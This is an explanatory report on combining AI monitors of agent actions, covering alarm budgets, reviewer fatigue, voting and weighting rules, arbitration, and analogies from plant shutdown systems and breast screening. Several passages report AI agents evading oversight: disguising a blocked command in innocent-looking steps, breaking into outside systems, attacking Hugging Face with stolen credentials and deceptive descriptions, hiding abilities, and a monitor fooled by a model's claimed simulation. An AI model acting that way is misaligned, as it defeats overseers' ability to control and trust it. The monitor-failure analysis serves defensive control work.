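All these costs apply to fixed thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold. A developer can assign a value to each catch and a cost to each false alarm, subtract the cost of running the monitor, and pick the threshold with the best balance. Or the developer can fix an alarm budget, as in the earlier comparison of the rules. The paper uses a budget, motivated by the costs of false reviews and blocks, but does not measure those costs in its experiments. Most developers would probably struggle to estimate the average cost of a miss, because one harmful action might delete a stale branch and another might leak customer data.

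Monitor operators know how many reviewers they have. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that review capacity sets the false alarm budget in practice, and describes an AI control experiment in which people could audit 2% of an agent's runs. In the running example, reviewing 2% of actions would mean 20,000 reviews a day, which is almost exactly the any-flag rule's load. That would occupy 208 people working eight-hour days, compared with two people for the all-agree rule.

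For a company with two reviewers, the relevant budget is therefore the tight one in the earlier comparison, 100 false alarms a day, where the all-agree pair caught 64 harmful actions and the any-flag pair caught 41. Some monitors cannot meet a budget like that on their own. If a language model gives its highest score to 2% of harmless actions, any threshold that lets it flag anything will produce a false alarm rate of at least 2%. Such a monitor could still be useful in an all-agree pair.

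### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that somebody reviews every alert promptly and always recognises a harmful action. Neither is likely once the queue is long.

Suppose the company uses the any-flag rule with 20 reviewers, who can handle 1,920 alerts a day. If they choose alerts at random, they will find about nine of the 96 harmful actions in the queue, whereas two people working through the all-agree queue would see 64. If they take the oldest alerts first, they will have a backlog of more than two months of work after a week. Delay is a problem even with a shorter queue. If flagged actions wait for approval, every false alarm holds up harmless work. If the actions go ahead, the reviewer learns of any harm after it has happened.

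#### Rare targets

People who look for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half of the searches and 30% when one was present in 1% of them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

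Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and that it has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the targets in those jobs at well below 1% of cases, which is about as rare as harmful actions in the company's any-flag queue. One explanation is that people get bored and their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

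The effect narrows the gap between the two rules because real alerts are much rarer in the any-flag queue. Under the all-agree rule, 39% of alerts are real, close to the rate in Wolfe's easier condition, compared with 0.5% under the any-flag rule, which is below the rate in the harder condition. If the company's reviewers miss 7% of the harmful actions in the all-agree queue and 30% in the any-flag queue, the all-agree rule leads to about 60 confirmed catches and the any-flag rule to about 67. The 19,830 extra alerts now add fewer than eight confirmed catches, or one for about every 2,600 extra reviews. If reviewers miss 40% in the any-flag queue, the any-flag rule leads to fewer confirmed catches than the all-agree rule.

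These figures come from people looking at pictures for a few seconds, so they are only a rough guide to how people perform when reading agents' logs for five minutes. The all-agree rule's advantage also depends on the monitors making unrelated errors. If their errors are correlated at φ = 0.4, only 1.7% of all-agree alerts are real, so reviewers would be searching for rare targets under either rule.

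Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including searching in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made people raise more false alarms. The company could do something similar by occasionally planting known harmful actions in the queue.

#### Too many alerts

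Hospitals have the most experience with alert fatigue, because their software warns doctors, nurses and pharmacists about drug interactions and missed tests. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a doctor who gets five alerts is about a quarter as likely to accept each one as a doctor who gets one. In the same study, a 5% increase in repeated alerts was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews a survey of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10.

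This evidence is weaker than it looks because the nurses reported on their own vigilance, and busy wards may differ from quiet ones in other ways. More importantly, overriding an alert is often correct. If the fourth and fifth alerts in a visit are less useful than the first, doctors should accept fewer of them, so a falling acceptance rate doesn't prove that doctors are missing anything.

The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too little help in telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they may have become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer alerts of any kind. For a desensitised reviewer, fixing the one monitor that keeps raising the same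 false alarm might be enough. An any-flag system with many specialised monitors has many chances to include such a monitor.

Turan included reviewer fatigue in the cost comparison, using a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. Letting through an action that should have been blocked cost 50, and a false alarm cost 1. For a reviewer who never tires, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything for review. For a reviewer who stays reliable for only 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were sent. With 50 reliable reviews, 39% got through when every action was sent and 22% when 72% were sent. These results assume the same reviewer fatigue as Turan's flooding attack.

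Turan also had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Some alerts that are false alarms under the formula would therefore be correct to a different reviewer.

### Reviewing the worst cases first

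Reviewers can prioritize alerts instead of taking them at random. The 20 people with the any-flag queue could start with the 164 alerts that both monitors flagged, which contain 64 harmful actions, and spend the rest of the day on split verdicts, which would yield about three more. They would then review about 67 harmful actions instead of nine. With a sorted queue, reviewers see at least as many harmful actions under the any-flag rule as under the all-agree rule, and choosing between the rules amounts to deciding how far down the queue to read.

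The number of flags shows how likely an action is to be harmful but not how much harm it does. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception and other risks, argues in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) that monitors should score severity from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. It gives the example of a reviewer who wants to see the worst 50 runs in a large batch of finished agent runs, which a yes-or-no monitor cannot pick out. Scores also let users set their own threshold instead of relying on one built in by the monitor's maker.

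Apollo tested 16 language models on 2,904 records of coding sessions into which it had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unwanted deletions. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the sessions in nearly the same order as Apollo's reference scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Exact scores were less reliable. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a company's whole production pipeline. The reference score for this session was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, although Sonnet had correctly identified the violation.

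If a score of 7 triggers a review, one of those three monitors would send this run to a person. Ranking is less sensitive to miscalibrated scores, because a model that scores everything two points too low still puts the cases in the right order. But if a developer ranks by one monitor's scores, the order depends on how that monitor rates severity. Apollo's reference scores also came from language models, and only 45 of the sessions had a score of 10, so the evidence is weakest for the cases that reviewers most need to see first.

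OpenAI uses severity levels to keep its human review queue short. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the company's March 2026 account of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes after it ends and gives suspicious ones a category and a severity level. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, or about seven a day, which a small team can read with care. Many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real session reached the highest level.

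The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, as well as cases nobody had reported. In one unreported case, an agent that had been refused access tried to disguise a command and build it in small, innocent-looking steps. OpenAI found that its prompt had encouraged this and changed the prompt. But the company says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Seven alerts a day could mean that serious misbehaviour is rare or that the monitor misses most of it.

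In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on agent logs in which any misbehaviour was already known. One collection came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff had recorded agents working on test tasks and labelled the cases of misbehaviour. A second contained risky behaviour from agents working for real users. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent cheated on its task and about 80% of those in which an agent hid its abilities. Most of the cases of hidden abilities were artificial, because METR had told the agents to do badly and then removed the instruction from the record.

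A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable only if misbehaviour is common. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* sums up the study's result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio would mean about 3% to 4% of the logs contained misbehaviour. At the company's base rate of 0.01%, the same auditor would raise more than 500 false alarms for each catch.

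Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate needs no human review of each alert, because the developer can correct for the expected false alarms:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If an auditor with a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 7.8% of logs, about 3% of all logs contain misbehaviour. This estimate is less reliable when misbehaviour is very rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, the auditor would flag 5.009% of logs, compared with 5% if there were no misbehaviour, and a tiny error in the measured false alarm rate would be larger than that difference.

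### AI investigators

AI can also review the alerts, at a lower cost than people. Apollo paid $0.42 to have Opus 4.8 score one coding session and $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash. At those prices, a second AI review of all 19,994 any-flag alerts would cost between $800 and $8,400 a day, compared with about $100,000 for human review.

Some jobs are too large for human review. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched 481 million records for similar cases. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per record, people would have needed more than 380 working years to do the same. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

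An AI investigator that can dismiss alerts is in effect another monitor that has to agree before one reaches a person. Its value therefore depends on whether it shares the monitors' errors. Suppose the company adds an investigator that passes on 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the monitors', people receive 77 harmful actions and about 200 false alarms. If it instead repeats 41% of the monitors' false alarms, as a second monitor does when φ is 0.4, people receive about 8,100 false alarms.

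Shared misses do more damage because nobody notices them. In one incident that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation, despite good evidence that it was on the real internet. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted this claim and flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An investigator that reads the same reasoning could dismiss an alert for the same bad reason.

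Using a model from another company may reduce shared errors. Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 between the scoring errors of some Claude models, and of 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It found no such pattern among Gemini models. The effect of model family was stronger here than Kohli or Jha found among judges and code monitors, so it may depend on the task.

The largest test of AI investigators so far began in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent about $400,000 on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and says it could not have done the work in time without them. It also says that human researchers with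 enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents' work was hard to check because they produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described the change as harmless. The investigating agent did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second agent, which METR asked to check the case, replied that the first investigator might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other attackers had approved it. About 5% of the attackers were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its investigators had lied.

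People can check an investigator by reading some of the alerts it dismissed, but few of those alerts involve harmful actions. In the example with unrelated errors, the investigator wrongly dismisses 19 harmful actions among about 19,700 alerts, so a person reading a random sample would open more than 1,000 on average to find one. Testing the investigator on known harmful actions takes much less work, as it does with a compromised monitor.

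## Voting, weighting and arbitration

A company with three or more monitors can use a k-of-n rule that falls between any-flag and all-agree, such as two-of-three. If the monitors' errors are unrelated and each monitor flags an action with probability p, a two-of-three rule raises an alert with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two monitors can flag, and the second covers all three flagging. For other values of k and n, the probability is the sum of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i monitors out of n.

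With three monitors like those in the running example, a two-of-three vote catches 89.6% of harmful actions and flags 0.03% of harmless ones, compared with 80% and 1% for one monitor alone. A majority vote moves any probability above one half closer to 1 and any probability below one half closer to 0. This helps when monitors usually flag harm and rarely flag anything else. But if each monitor catches only 40% of some subtle kind of harm, the vote catches 35%.

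Two equally good monitors with fixed thresholds cannot catch more than a single monitor does at the same false alarm rate, as the coin-toss example showed. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that three is the smallest number that can. In their example, four detectors each catch 95% of targets with a false alarm rate of 5%. Requiring at least two of the four to flag catches 99.95% with a false alarm rate of 1.4%.

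For the company, the daily figures are:

| Flags needed | Three monitors: harmful actions caught | Three monitors: false alarms | Five monitors: harmful actions caught | Five monitors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 29,698 | nearly 100 | 49,005 |
| 2 | 90 | 298 | 99 | 980 |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 94 | 10 |
| 4 | – | – | 74 | almost none |
| 5 | – | – | 33 | almost none |

With three monitors, requiring two flags instead of three adds 38 catches and 297 false alarms. Requiring only one adds about 10 more catches and 29,400 more false alarms. At $5 a review, the two-flag rule costs about $12,300 a day if a miss costs $1,000, and $105,900 if a miss costs $10,000. Both totals are lower than those of any one- or two-monitor option in the earlier cost comparison, but they exclude the cost of running the third monitor and assume that the monitors' errors are unrelated.

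### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Engineers face the same choice when they combine sensors that shut down a process plant, for example when the pressure gets too high. A broken sensor can fail to call for a needed shutdown, equivalent to a miss, or call for a needless one, equivalent to a false alarm. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) analyzes both kinds of failure for the four usual voting arrangements in safety instrumented systems (SIS).

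| Arrangement | Rule | Chance of failing when needed | Needless shutdowns, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | – | 3.3% | 1 |
| One-of-two | any-flag | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two-of-two | all-agree | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Two-of-three | majority | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

Kenexis recommends a single sensor wherever it meets both the safety target and the limit on needless shutdowns. One-of-two suits plants that need more safety and can tolerate twice as many needless shutdowns. Two-of-two is acceptable only where the safety requirement is low, because it fails twice as often as one sensor. Plants choose two-of-three, the most expensive and complex arrangement, when they need a high level of safety but can't tolerate the needless shutdowns of one-of-two.

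The wiring also determines how a missing vote counts. Each sensor normally holds a circuit closed, and the plant shuts down when the circuit loses power, so a broken wire counts as a vote to shut down. A developer who treats a crashed monitor as a refusal makes the same choice.

#### The beta factor

Those figures assume that sensors fail independently. Engineers usually correct for common causes with the beta factor, β, which is the share of one sensor's failures that come from a cause shared with the others. Let q be the chance that one sensor has failed, unnoticed, when the plant needs it. The formulas that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give for the chance that the whole arrangement fails can then be written as:

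one-of-two: (4/3) · [(1 − β)q]² + βq

two-of-three: 4 · [(1 − β)q]² + βq

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses a slightly simpler version that omits the factor (1 − β). The first term in each formula covers independent failures. The factor of 4/3 replaces 1 because hidden failures build up between inspections, so two sensors are most likely to be broken together late in the interval. Two-of-three has three pairs of sensors that could fail, so its factor is three times as large, or 4. The last term, βq, covers the common causes and is the same in both formulas. The fuller versions from the international standard IEC 61508, listed in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), have the same 3-to-1 ratio between their first terms and also share a last term.

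For a sensor with q = 1%, the chances of failure are:

| Arrangement | No common causes (β = 0) | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-two | 0.013% | 0.11% |
| Two-of-three | 0.040% | 0.13% |

Without common causes, two-of-three fails three times as often as one-of-two. With a 10% common-cause share, it fails only 1.2 times as often, because the common-cause term is now far larger than the rest. The ratio falls less for sensors that fail more often, to about 1.5 with Kenexis' 3.3%.

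Common causes reduce the benefits of two-of-three voting too. If one in ten needless votes also came from a common cause, two-of-three voting would produce at least 1/10 as many needless shutdowns as one sensor, rather than 1/520 as many.

A two-of-two arrangement, by contrast, looks safer as β rises. In reply to a user who asked why, exida, which makes software for these calculations, explains that the arrangement fails if either sensor fails, and that at least one sensor is broken less often when the failures coincide. For the same reason, the company's all-agree pair caught more harmful actions as φ rose.

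In this model, if one sensor has failed, the chance that a second has also failed is q + β(1 − q). The section on correlated errors gives the same expression with φ in place of β, so β and φ can be compared directly. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a 37-question checklist in IEC 61508 gives β values between 1% and 10% for sensors, although critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The average φ of 0.39 among Kohli's language-model judges is about four times the top of that range.

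The near-tie between one-of-two and two-of-three depends on the assumption that a common cause always disables every sensor. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a refined model in which the third sensor fails in only half the cases where two have failed together. Two-of-three does worse under this model, because two failures are enough to defeat it and three sensors form more pairs that can fail together. Its common-cause term doubles, and in the example its chance of failure rises to 0.24%, about twice that of one-of-two.

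The same assumption matters a great deal for AI monitors. Suppose the errors of each pair of the company's three monitors have a φ of 0.4. If shared errors always involve all three monitors, the two-of-three rule catches about 86 harmful actions and raises about 4,200 false alarms a day. If, at the same φ, the third monitor makes only half the errors that the other two share, the rule catches 79 harmful actions and raises about 8,100 false alarms, which is little better than one monitor alone.

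### Weighting the votes

A k-of-n rule gives every monitor one vote, which makes sense only if the monitors are about equally good. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, found the best rule for detectors of unequal quality whose errors are unrelated. Each monitor adds a number to a total:

- A flag adds log(detection rate / false alarm rate).
- No flag adds log(miss rate / correct-pass rate), where the correct-pass rate is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

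Each monitor's verdict has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that verdict occurs on harmful actions than on harmless ones. Assuming the monitors' errors are unrelated, the system can multiply these ratios or, equivalently, add their logarithms. It raises an alert if the sum of the logarithms exceeds a cut-off. If all the monitors are equally good, the sum depends only on the number of flags, so the best rule is a k-of-n rule, which raises an alert when at least k of the n monitors flag the action.

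Suppose monitor A has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, while monitor B's rates are 50% and 10%. With natural logarithms, a flag from A adds log(0.80/0.01) = 4.38 and no flag from A adds log(0.20/0.99) = −1.60. For B, the numbers are 1.61 and −0.59.

| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 400 | 5.99 |
| Only A flags | 44 | 3.79 |
| Only B flags | 1.01 | 0.01 |
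| Neither flags | 0.11 | −2.19 |

If only B flags an action, B's flag and A's failure to flag almost exactly cancel out, so the action is about as likely to be harmful as one that no monitor has checked.

Lowering the cut-off produces three familiar rules:

| Cut-off | Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 3.79 and 5.99 | all-agree | 40% | 0.1% |
| Between 0.01 and 3.79 | follow A, ignore B | 80% | 1% |
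| Between −2.19 and 0.01 | any-flag | 90% | 10.9% |

The any-flag and all-agree rules are therefore the same weighted rule with different cut-offs, and the right cut-off depends on the base rate and the costs. An alert is worth raising if the probability of harm times the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of a review. At the company's base rate, with $5 reviews, the cut-off is 3.9 if a miss costs $1,000, which makes all-agree the best rule. The cut-off falls to 1.6 if a miss costs $10,000, which makes A alone best, and to −0.7 if a miss costs $100,000, which makes any-flag best. A developer who doesn't know the base rate can instead set the cut-off to keep the system within an alarm budget, as Thomopoulos and colleagues do.

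Giving unequal monitors equal votes can make the combined system worse than its best monitor alone. Suppose the company adds monitor C, which is as weak as B, and requires two flags out of three. The system now catches 65% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, both worse than A alone. It raises an alert when only B and C flag, where the likelihood ratio is 5, but not when only A flags, where the ratio is 25. A weighted rule would rank the second case above the first.

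#### Where the weights come from

Kallas notes that the rule requires each monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate, along with the base rate and costs. Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions puts the detection rate of its command monitor between 70% and 91%. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the likelihood ratio for a flag is then between 175 and 228, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the ratio for no flag is between 0.09 and 0.30. Anthropic would therefore know fairly well how much weight to give a flag from this monitor, but not how much the absence of one should offset a flag from another monitor.

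Correlated errors make the multiplication inaccurate. In the running example with two equal monitors, the rule for unrelated errors gives a double flag a likelihood ratio of 6,400, but with φ at 0.4 the true ratio is about 173. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated errors by adding terms for the correlations between every pair of detectors, every group of three and so on. Five monitors have 26 such correlations on harmful actions and another 26 on harmless ones, far more than a developer could estimate from a few dozen real cases. Strongly correlated monitors also lack independent evidence, and no choice of weights can supply it.

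Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, still list missing reports and poorly calibrated uncertainty among the open problems for sensor networks. They explain that sensors usually send verdicts rather than measurements to save power and bandwidth. That reason rarely applies to monitors of AI agents, since passing on a score takes almost no extra power or bandwidth. When Thomopoulos and colleagues let each detector add a few bits to express its confidence, the combination performed almost as well as one that used all the raw data.

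Research on AI control supports using diverse monitors and ranking by likelihood. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, diverse monitors outperformed repeated copies of one monitor. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* found that using likelihood ratios to decide where to intervene caught more harm within a fixed budget than a simple baseline.

### The Sentinel Agents test

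*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares several combining rules on messages between AI agents that plan a trip together. The November 2026 version of the test uses 1,000 artificial messages. Half are attacks, including planted instructions, attempts to leak data and false statements. The other half are harmless but deliberately difficult. Some, for example, quote an attack to discuss it.

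Their system combined three monitors. The first searched for four text patterns, such as "ignore" followed by "instruction". The second checked for suspicious behaviour over several messages, such as a sudden burst, but it rarely applied because nearly every conversation contained only one message. The third was a language model that rated each message for five kinds of risk. They ran the test once with Gemma 4 12B as the third monitor and once with Qwen3 8B, which was more cautious about flagging messages and rarely did so.

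| Rule | With Gemma 4: attacks caught | With Gemma 4: false alarms | With Qwen3: attacks caught | With Qwen3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any of the three flags | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Text patterns and model both flag | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Two of the three flag | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |

With Gemma 4, the any-flag rule added 27 false alarms and caught no additional attacks, because Gemma 4 had already caught everything the other monitors could catch. With Qwen3, the rule raised the detection rate from 43% to 55% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 12%.

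Chair and Varshney's rule predicts this difference. The text patterns alone caught 26% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 10%, so a flag from them has a likelihood ratio of 2.6. If Gemma 4 doesn't flag the same message, the combined ratio falls to about 0.5, and the message is less likely to be an attack than an average one. If Qwen3 doesn't flag it, the combined ratio is still about 1.5. Half the messages were attacks, so if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the rule flags a message when the ratio is above 1. A flag from the patterns alone is therefore enough when they are paired with Qwen3, but not when they are paired with Gemma 4.

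The gain with Qwen3 would look much worse in ordinary traffic. At the company's base rate, the same changes in detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 8,000 more false alarms for each additional catch. The actual number might be lower, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately put the patterns' trigger phrases into harmless messages.

Requiring all the monitors to agree severely reduced detection. The text patterns caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 harder ones, so the all-agree rule missed every hard attack, including those a language model had found. The two-of-three vote did little better because the behavioural monitor was almost inactive, so the vote usually needed both of the others to flag. Gosmar and Dahl also tried a cascade that lets only the two most precise patterns flag on their own, and its results exactly matched those of Gemma 4 alone.

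Changing the threshold helped Qwen3 more than changing the combining rule. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds on half of the conversations and tested them on the other half. Qwen3's detection rate rose from 40% to 69%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. It had rated most of the attacks it missed as risky, but below the original threshold. Gemma 4's thresholds were already about right, and its results barely changed. A developer who compared combining rules before adjusting the thresholds would have concluded that Qwen3 needed to be combined with the text patterns, when it mostly needed a lower threshold.

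The test is limited because a language model wrote the messages, which may make them easier for other language models to classify, and because both monitors were small models running on a laptop. The difficulty levels also largely reflect whether an attack contains the phrases the patterns look for, so the patterns might do better on real attacks.

### Arbitration

When monitors disagree, a system can ask for another opinion instead of deciding in advance what a split verdict means. Breast screening offers the most evidence on how well this works. In many programmes, two people read each woman's X-rays separately. If they disagree about whether to recall her for more tests, a third reader or a discussion settles it, a step doctors call arbitration.

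Without arbitration, a recall by either radiologist counts, as under the any-flag rule. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second, who did not know the first's verdicts, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about seven recalls for each additional cancer, against fewer than five for the first radiologist. Each additional catch in the running example took far more alerts, 620, mainly because harmful actions are much rarer among the company's agents than cancer is in screening.

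*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway's breast screening programme. Two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either radiologist leads to a discussion. If the two can't agree, they consult a third.

| First scores | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
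|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist suspicious | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 |
| Both suspicious | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 |

Recalling every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have meant 50,022 recalls instead of 19,780. Recalling only women whom both flagged would have missed 697 cancers, or 23% of those the programme found. The discussion avoided most of the extra recalls and most of the missed cancers.

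Some women dismissed at arbitration later turned out to have cancer, with 117 diagnosed before the next screening and 277 at it. Some of these tumours may have been absent or too small to recognise at the first screening. But the odds of a diagnosis before the next screening were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for women whom neither radiologist had found suspicious, so the overruled flags still contained some information. Neither radiologist had been suspicious in 735 of the 911 cases where cancer appeared between screenings, so no way of combining their verdicts would have helped in those cases.

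Smaller British audits also suggest that disagreements deserve attention. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 128 cancers among 5,635 cases that went to a third reader, and *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 40 among 815 disagreements. In these two services and in Norway, arbitration found cancer in 2% to 5% of split verdicts. The corresponding figure for harmful actions in the running example is 0.16%, so human arbitration there would find far fewer per case reviewed.

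#### When the arbiter overrules a better detector

An arbiter can discard the flags that made another detector worth adding. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google on past X-rays from 45,602 women in London. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in ordinary work. The researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that the original readers had missed.

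| | Two humans: detection rate | Two humans: false alarm rate | Human and AI: detection rate | Human and AI: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration (either recalls) | 55.7% | 8.7% | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| After arbitration | 48.0% | 3.5% | 49.2% | 3.2% |

The AI system added almost ten percentage points to the detection rate before arbitration, but only about one point after it. The arbiters removed most of the false alarms but also overruled the AI system in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of these, the original screening had not detected the cancer.

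Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI system had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who looked there and found healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the flag. In 24 cases, however, the AI system had marked only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the system could help readers recognise such cases. An AI monitor that returns only a score creates a similar problem, because a reviewer who can't find what raised the score will probably dismiss the alert.

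Using the AI system halved the number of first readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. The increase depended heavily on local practice. It was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrated all recalls. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The readers also have to form their opinions separately. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who know the first verdict tend to copy it, particularly when it is a recall. The copied recalls look like agreement, so they bypass arbitration and lead to more false positives. A developer should likewise avoid showing a monitor any other monitor's verdict before it has given its own.

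#### Arbitration between monitors

If the arbiter is a third monitor of the same quality, arbitration gives exactly the same results as a two-of-three vote, but the third monitor checks fewer actions. In the running example with unrelated errors, the first two monitors disagree on 19,830 of a million actions, so the third has to check only about 2% of the traffic.

The company could therefore afford a much more expensive arbiter. With one that caught 95% of harmful actions and had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system would make about 94 catches and raise 120 false alarms a day. But actions that split the monitors are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the developer should measure the arbiter's rates on those actions.

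### Graded responses

A system can respond differently depending on how many monitors flag an action. For example, it could log an action if only one monitor flags it and block the action if both do. If the company's two monitors make unrelated errors, this would block 64 harmful and about 100 harmless actions a day, and log another 32 harmful and 19,798 harmless ones. With a weighted total, each response has its own cut-off, which is higher for responses that do more damage when they are mistaken.

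Gosmar and Dahl propose a similar division for their agents, with one layer that blocks critical threats before delivery and another that flags less serious ones afterwards. Speed is part of the reason. On their laptop, matching text patterns took a fraction of a millisecond per message, while Gemma 4 took more than nine seconds. A developer can run a slow monitor in the background without delaying the agents, but it can't stop a message that has already arrived.

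In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe how a Scottish screening service tried a graded response. The service added an AI system to the usual two human readers for 10,889 women. If only the AI system suggested a recall, human readers looked at the woman's X-rays again before deciding whether to recall her. They reviewed 1,345 women this way, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. Automatic recall would have brought back 1,290 more women. The extra review took 30 seconds or less in 63% of cases.

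Logging is a weaker response than a second look because the action goes ahead. In the company's case, 32 harmful actions a day would run and only be logged. That may be acceptable for reversible changes, but not for a leaked password or a deleted database. The company could block irreversible actions on a single flag and keep the two-flag rule for everything else.

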